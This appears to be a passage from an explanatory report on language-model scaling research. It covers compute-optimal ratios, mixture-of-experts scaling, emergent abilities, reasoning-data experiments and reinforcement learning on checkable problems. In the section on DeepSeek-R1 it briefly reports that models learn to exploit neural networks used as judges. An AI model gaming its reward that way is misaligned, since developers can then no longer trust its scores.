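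The practical advice therefore still held after the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found another flaw in the original paper. The stated parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by the paper's descriptions of the models. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts were used.

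### Diminishing returns

The next table applies the corrected formula to larger budgets, dividing each one in the best way.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 180 billion | 2.14 | |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 | 0.08 |
| 10^28 | 11 trillion | 155 trillion | 1.84 | 0.04 |

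Each row has a hundred times as much compute as the one above and 56% less reducible loss, so the absolute gain shrinks from row to row. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, which is nearly two and a half years of growth if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year.

The lower rows are long extrapolations, and their weakest part is the floor. At 10^26 FLOP the formula predicts only 0.06 of reducible loss, but the original and corrected estimates of the floor differ by 0.12. The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* includes a fit to a different web dataset, with a floor of 1.87 and both exponents at 0.353.

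Other researchers have tested how well the formula predicts larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions become less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target run grows. Videau and colleagues attribute part of this error to the formula adding separate penalties for size and text, which assumes that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In their data, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. To allow for this, they raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. This reduced the average error on the largest runs in their own experiment from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another team's data the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

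An error of 5% is about 0.1 in loss, more than the entire reducible loss in the 10^26 row. The two formulas also give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of about 100 at frontier scale. Besiroglu and colleagues had already estimated a plausible range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is well supported near the scale of the original experiments but much less certain for today's largest models.

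### Why developers go past the optimum

Developers now train models on far more text than the 20-to-1 ratio implies, a practice called overtraining, because smaller models cost less to serve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget.

By the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model, half the size of Chinchilla, would need 3.6 trillion training tokens, or about 104 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, an extra 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But at 2 operations per parameter, each token the model reads or writes in use would take 7 × 10^10 fewer operations. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have taken less compute in total.

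To match Chinchilla's loss, a model a quarter of its size would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times the training compute. A model below about 11 billion parameters could not match it with any amount of text, because the loss from its small size alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. These figures are rough, since Videau and colleagues found the formula least accurate for models that include heavily overtrained ones.

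Overtraining also complicates any comparison of compute with ability. An overtrained model has a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved.

### Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models

The original experiments used dense models. Recent studies have repeated them for mixture-of-experts models.

Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models to measure how much compute this design saves. In one set of experiments, they held the compute per token constant and raised the number of experts from 2 to 256, so each token used a smaller share of the model. Loss fell with each increase and was lowest when 0.8% of the experts were active. Using more, smaller experts in place of a few large ones also reduced loss up to a point, after which it rose again.

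The saving also grew with the compute budget, whereas earlier work by Clark and colleagues had suggested that extra experts help large models less. Hoffmann and colleagues had noted that Clark's team, like Kaplan's, trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have understated the benefit. Tian and colleagues instead adjusted the number of tokens to each model and budget. But they ran these experiments at no more than 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the pilot model that confirmed their prediction of a sevenfold saving was also far smaller than a frontier model.

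In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) also found that the loss at a given compute budget falls as the share of inactive experts rises. The best model has more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it can train on more text for the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirms this pattern in separate runs. Developers cannot keep adding experts indefinitely, because all of them have to fit in memory. When Abnar and colleagues capped the total number of parameters, leaving too many inactive increased the loss.

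According to Tian and colleagues' fitted curves, at 10^24 FLOP the best mixture-of-experts model uses about half as much compute per token as the best dense model and trains on about twice as much text, so it sees roughly four times as many tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per active parameter is therefore less extreme than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, though it is probably still well above the optimum.

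### Why the curves are so regular

Nobody has an agreed explanation for the power law. Most theories trace it to the structure of the data.

One group of theories treats learning as drawing a map of a space from scattered points. Although text varies in a huge number of ways, the patterns that matter for prediction might depend on a smaller number of underlying factors, *d*, called the intrinsic dimension. More examples place the points closer together and reduce the error between them, but the more dimensions there are, the more points it takes to fill the space. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an exponent for data of

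2*β* / (2*β* + *d*)

where *β* measures how smoothly the correct answer changes from one point to the next. If *β* is 1 and *d* is 4, the exponent is one third, and ten times as much data divides the error by 2.2. If *d* is 18, the exponent is 0.1 and the error falls only by a factor of 1.3. The same formula holds for dense models, which would explain why both designs follow power laws.

Another theory, from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Eric Michaud and colleagues, divides what a model learns into many separate skills or facts. Some, such as ending a sentence with a full stop, help predict many tokens, while others help only rarely. If a model learns the most useful ones first, and their usefulness falls off as a power law, the loss also falls as a power law. The loss falls smoothly even though each skill may appear suddenly, because it averages over thousands of them.

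A smooth loss curve is consistent with both theories, so it does not show which is right. There is also evidence that data is not the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, on the same text. The transformers needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The two designs therefore improve at different rates as compute grows, which would not happen if the data alone determined the exponent. The models were tiny, with under 30 million parameters. Among transformers, the post-2017 improvements that the team tested saved compute but left the exponent almost unchanged.

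None of these theories predicts which tasks a model can do at a given loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss and be good at different things. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse on college mathematics and formal logic. Some of these tests are short, so chance may explain part of the difference. Abnar and colleagues found a more systematic difference among models with equal loss. Those with more inactive experts did worse at reading comprehension. They suspect that these models do too little computation per token for tasks that require reasoning. In a further experiment, writing out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones.

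## Controlled experiments on scale and reasoning tasks

A model with a lower loss predicts text better, but that could come mostly from better grammar and more facts, with little improvement in reasoning. To find out, researchers train models of different sizes on the same text and test them on questions. Early results suggested that some abilities appear quite suddenly as models grow.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

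In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of "emergent" abilities, which they defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a chart, the score stays at the level of random guessing as compute increases, then rises steeply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the curve.

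| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Benefiting from written-out steps on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

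In the last row, scale brought an improvement that people had expected to require a new design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that its design or its training objective might be the cause. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, which had the same basic design and about eight times as much training compute.

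Compute alone does not determine when an ability appears. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds.

### How scoring can create a jump

The jumps may come from how researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the final answer right with probability *p*^10.

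| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily from 50% to 95% accuracy on single steps would appear to gain the ability to solve ten-step problems quite suddenly. At 50% it would solve about one problem in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a 100-problem test. Real steps are not fully independent, but the calculation gives roughly the right shape for the curve.

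Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exactly correct answers, performance jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the same outputs showed gradual improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

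"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also produced jumps in the measured performance of image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

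Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models already assigned more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring was the full explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick one answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that this scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

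Both sides agree that larger models do better, but they disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the improvement. For users, the jump is real either way, because a single wrong step invalidates a proof.

### A threshold of loss

Loss may predict these abilities better than model size does. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and design. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, the team tested them on 12 sets of questions.

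Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size, so a small model trained for a long time could match a large one trained briefly. This suggests that, for a given design and dataset, extra parameters and extra text improve test scores only by lowering the loss.

Scores on tests of trivia, reading comprehension and common sense rose from the start as the loss fell. Scores on MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese) and school-level maths word problems in English and Chinese stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues think these tests have a threshold because they are harder.

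They also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring could explain the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2 and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but that is weak evidence of ability, because a model can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident. On a four-option question, a model that can't tell which option is correct has an average penalty of 1.5 if it puts all its probability on a random option, but 0.75 if it gives every option 25%.

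The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer, but OpenAI has since similarly described abilities appearing at particular losses in its own models. Models with the same loss can still differ in ability if their designs differ. For example, Abnar and colleagues found that, at the same loss, mixture-of-experts models with more inactive experts were worse at reading comprehension.

### Predicting test scores from compute

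Even above the threshold, multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, traced this difficulty to the incorrect answer choices. They measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute in five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

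The first measure was the probability a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written next. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, this probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the other listed options lowered that share to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further.

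Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the strongest wrong option 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 4% but the wrong one 5%, so it gets the question wrong despite doubling the probability of the correct answer. Predicting the result therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option too. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the correlation, so a smoother scoring rule is not always enough to make progress predictable.

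Much of this noise averages out over a whole test. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula predicts total scores quite well:

−ln(accuracy) = *A* / compute^*α*

The constants *A* and *α* differ from test to test. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

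For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, an accuracy of 1% rises to 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75%. The gains are small at first, largest in the middle and smaller again near the top. The ten-step example gives the same kind of curve if the loss on each step falls as a power law, because the logarithm of *p*^10 is ten times the logarithm of *p*. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple do not commit to this or any other explanation of why their formula works.

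The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training data was 75% general web text, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks covering science, common sense, trivia, language, mathematics and programming. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP with about 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

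Earlier methods predicted the loss first and then converted it into a test score. In the Apple comparison, this roughly tripled the relative error, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. A version of the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens also worked for overtrained models, with an average error of 1.8 points on the held-out runs.

The formula does not settle the dispute about sudden abilities, because the team fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. It describes how a score grows once a model has begun to succeed, but it cannot predict when that success will begin.

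The choice of training text mattered a great deal. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, with 44 compute budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Accuracy on several general tests again followed the formula. But on mathematics and programming, the models stayed at chance at every budget, so over this range more compute brought no measurable gain in those skills without suitable training text.

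### Whether reasoning needs parameters or text

The best balance between model size and training text may also depend on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Like Hoffmann and colleagues, they looked for the best model size at each budget, but they judged it by the loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions, each on either factual knowledge or code.

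Knowledge questions favoured more parameters than the usual balance between model size and training text, and code favoured more text. One possible reason was that the training mix contained about 58% fact-rich documents and only 20% code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80%, and the share of fact-rich text from 22% to 85%, at the smallest compute budget. The best model size for a skill increased with that skill's share of the mix. But at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress. A model can apply one rule of syntax to many programs, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately.

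At the smallest compute budget, increasing the share of code in the training data reduced loss on code tests more than moving up to the next budget did.

If code is a fair stand-in for reasoning, training a small model on a lot of text should damage its reasoning less than its knowledge. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model fits this pattern because it lagged behind the larger one mainly on knowledge, though it needed more thinking tokens to keep up on reasoning. Roberts and colleagues chose code because reasoning is hard to define, but some code tests partly measure familiarity with particular software libraries.

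### Reasoning without written steps

Another group of experiments tests "implicit" reasoning, in which a model has to combine facts without writing down intermediate steps. If the training text includes the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, the model should be able to work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on artificial collections of linked facts, and on a real one with about 310,000 facts. They then tested the models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it. For each collection, a model of a certain size reached about the best possible loss, and larger models did no better. When the links between the facts were more complex, it took a larger model to reach that loss.

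Wang and colleagues measured complexity by how unpredictable a random walk from fact to fact would be. Each additional bit of complexity required about 124 more parameters, which is about 0.008 bits per parameter. An earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. The two studies measure information differently, so the ratio between their figures doesn't show precisely how many more parameters reasoning needs than memorisation. But Wang and colleagues believe that part of the gap exists because reasoning over facts is much harder than storing them.

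The first version of *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* (2025) concluded that too many parameters might hurt reasoning. The more cautious revised version concludes that larger models can match the best result but may overfit if trained for too long. In most of the artificial experiments, training lasted 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples, which is about 100 passes over 100,000 facts. Developers of frontier models don't usually repeat their text that many times, so these experiments are not good evidence that frontier models are too large.

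Longer chains of facts are much harder. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions requiring two, three or four steps. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that a model needs more layers to carry out more sequential steps, because each layer can only use what earlier layers have produced.

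As a language model grows, its ability to recall facts may improve faster than its ability to combine them. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) reports this pattern in Meta's LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. To complete a sentence about the mother of the singer of a song, a model must first identify the singer and then recall the singer's mother. Evidence that the models performed the first step became clearer as they grew, but evidence for the second step did not.

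These limits apply to answers that a model gives straight away. When it writes out its working, it can do one step at a time and read each result back, so it does not need enough layers to do all the steps in one pass.

### Code and worked solutions in the training text

The C4 experiment suggests that models learn mathematics and programming from particular kinds of text. To find out which, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how individual training documents affected the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how a model's answers would change if a document were removed and the model were trained again. Actually retraining the model for each of millions of documents would take far too much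 computation.

Researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points or the solution to a linear equation.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, and many of them explained the method or contained code that carried it out. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many examples rather than looked up individual answers.

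Code was also overrepresented among the documents that most influenced reasoning, including those that made a correct answer less likely. Code therefore appears to affect reasoning, but adding more of it might not help overall. The study covered only simple problems that the models could already solve reliably, and it estimated the effect of removing documents without retraining the models.

In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, changing only the balance between general mathematical web text and worked solutions. They measured the models' loss on GSM8K solutions.

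| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 80% | 2.148 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

Making worked solutions the first 10% of the training data made a large difference without extra compute. The poor results at the bottom of the table are partly due to repetition. The collection of worked solutions had only 277 million tokens, so the model trained on nothing else went through it about 36 times and memorised it. The model trained with a 20% share went through it about seven times. When the team added more distinct solutions, the best share rose.

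Broad coverage of facts also mattered. In a separate experiment with an artificial world of 64 objects, Huang and colleagues trained small models on single facts and on chains of reasoning that used only some of those facts. A mixture worked better than either alone when the models had to reason with facts they had never seen in a chain. Surprisingly, the best mixture generally had a larger share of single facts when the chains were longer, perhaps because long chains use up the training budget without covering many new facts.

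Timing had a smaller effect unless the delay was long. When worked solutions made up 20% of the text, spreading them evenly through training gave a loss of 1.744. Holding them back for the first 40% gave 1.771, and saving them all for the last fifth gave 2.411. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tested timing at a larger scale, with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, including reasoning examples in pretraining brought benefits that saving the same examples for post-training could not fully provide.

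Other experiments show that changing the mix of training data can improve one kind of task and harm another. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) trained models on nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code did better on ARC-Challenge but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday physical situations. *REER-PT* (2026) added written reasoning to existing training documents. Results improved in knowledge, general reasoning, and science and mathematics, but fell on all three programming tests. One suggested reason is that the added reasoning interrupted the structure of the code.

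Training on a task does not always help much. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only 30% of the training mix. Performance changed detectably with the amount of task-specific training data on 14 of 27 tasks.

Training data can be useful without containing facts about the world. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models on abstract, rule-based data before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. This first stage improved the later training in all three areas. Since the abstract data contained no real-world knowledge, the models must have learned something more general from it, such as ways of handling and combining information.

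### The distance from frontier scale

All these experiments are much smaller than frontier training runs. The next table compares the largest runs with 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models. The compute figures come from the usual rule, except the one that Roberts and colleagues stated.

| Study | Largest model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | 10^26 FLOP is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
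| Du and colleagues | 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 times |
| *Front-Loading Reasoning* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 2,100 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion | 350 billion | 3.6 × 10^22 | 2,800 times |
| Roberts and colleagues | 8 billion | varied | 3 × 10^21 | 33,000 times |
| Huang and colleagues | 150 million | 10 billion | 9 × 10^18 | 11 million times |

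Krajewski and colleagues checked their formula on runs at most 6.7 times larger than the largest they had fitted it to. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 17,000 times larger.

The effects of data may also change with scale. At the smallest compute budget in the Roberts study, the best model size for a skill varied by more than 30% depending on which text the team used to measure loss. At the three largest budgets, the variation was smaller but still above 10%. The best data mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one, especially if the large one needs more worked solutions than anyone has collected.

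The tests are also much easier than the problems that frontier models now solve. GSM8K, the hardest mathematics test in the studies by Du and Krajewski, consists of school-level problems with a few steps each. Small models would mostly score zero on research mathematics, so researchers could not use their scores to extrapolate to larger models.

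## Experiments with reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since late 2024, developers have used a growing share of their compute after pretraining, partly because the supply of human-written text is limited. They use some of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose solutions a program can check, and some for inference, in which the finished model thinks for longer or makes more attempts. Both can raise scores in mathematics and science without a larger base model.

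### How reinforcement learning works on checkable problems

DeepSeek described an early case in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it into an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first having it imitate worked examples. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, giving its reasoning first and then a final answer in a fixed format.
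2. A program scored the answers. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Using the right format also earned a reward.
3. The program compared each score with the average for the same question.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from a recent version of itself.

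The comparison in the third part uses the formula

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole answer because the individual steps are not graded.

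DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and answer length jumped. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute used at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

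DeepSeek scored answers with simple rules because it had found that models learn to exploit neural networks used as judges. Relying on rules makes the method easiest to apply in mathematics and programming. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the company added several thousand demonstrations and further rounds of training.

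Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, under this formula, if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For a question that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, this happens about 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

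### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model write a longer chain of reasoning, but how much this helps depends on what the model writes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on addition problems with up to six digits. Dalton gave the reasoning written by one version to the others and asked them for the final answer. Reasoning from the version trained with reinforcement learning led to more correct answers, whichever version finished the problem. But Dalton could read the carried digits from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. At least in this simple task, the training seems to have improved the written reasoning more than the information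 the model held internally.

A developer can also have a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |

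These successes are useful only if there is a way to identify them. One way is to vote, taking the most common final answer. With 16 attempts per question, voting raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. But voting fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one, which is likely on problems the model rarely solves. A program that checks proofs or runs tests can find one correct solution among thousands of failures. Extra attempts therefore help most in the same fields as reinforcement learning, where checking is reliable.

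Teams of agents make more progress by sharing partial results, because one agent can build on another's work instead of starting again. They also use more compute per agent, since each one has to read what the others have written.

### How performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the results of reinforcement learning are as predictable as those of pretraining. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these problems, and every 100 training steps they measured the average share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

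score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. If *B* is 2, about the value for their best recipe, twice *C*_mid brings 80% of the gain, four times brings 94% and eight times brings 98%, so further doublings add very little.

The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then extended the run to 100,000, and the scores stayed close to the prediction. A forecast for Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, also held when they trained it for nearly three times as long as the fitted period.

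The ceiling depends on the method. The ScaleRL recipe combined existing techniques and had an estimated ceiling of 61%, higher than those of four published recipes. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, although they slowed progress at first. Many other common adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a developer who compares methods only at small scale may choose the wrong one.

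A fitted ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one collection of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. These curves also measure performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, which is easier to predict than performance on other kinds of problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on other kinds of task. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model for 200 steps, fitted two curves to the results, and continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. One was the S-shaped curve, and the other added a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, with no ceiling. When the training problems were all mathematics, the curve without a ceiling predicted the later scores better. When they added coding problems, progress levelled off and the S-shaped curve did better. Predictions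 were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, so steady gains are weak evidence that there is no ceiling. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported such gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

Developers could at first increase the compute used for reinforcement learning very quickly because they were using so little. If reinforcement learning uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, it can grow about 27-fold before the two are equal. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI researchers quoted by Transformer in 2025 thought this pace could not last much more than a year. After that, post-training compute can grow only about as fast as a developer's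 supply of chips, unless the developer diverts compute from other uses.

### How pretraining affects the gains

A stronger base model gains more from the same reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues found that Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. However, the two models differ in design and training data as well as size.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled both stages of training by using chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in the solution. In the second part of the study, they combined different amounts of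 pretraining and reinforcement learning in models of four sizes.

Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Models trained on more games also gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

Shen and colleagues then used their formulas to calculate the best way to divide a total compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. When compute was scarce, starting reinforcement learning early on a weak model was a poor choice. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains, so it was better to spend a larger share on reinforcement learning.

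The same relationships held in a language model with 1 billion parameters, saved at 14 points in training between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. This makes the chess result more credible, but it is still evidence from one small model. The prediction from loss applies only within a series of similar models, because models of different designs can have the same loss but different ability.

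These results are direct evidence that pretraining scale still matters when reinforcement learning produces the final gains. Comparing a reasoning model with its own base model doesn't measure pretraining's contribution, because both had the same pretraining.

### The equivalent in pretraining compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the gain from reasoning training as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They estimated how much pretraining compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score, using a curve of test score against training compute, as Epoch AI does to estimate undisclosed training runs. They then divided this by the compute of the reasoning model's likely predecessor to get the "compute-equivalent gain".

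On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Estimates of the gain across several models and three science and mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

Researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the gain. The effects multiply, so if the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about three. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20, so that half of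 the gain requires more compute for every answer.

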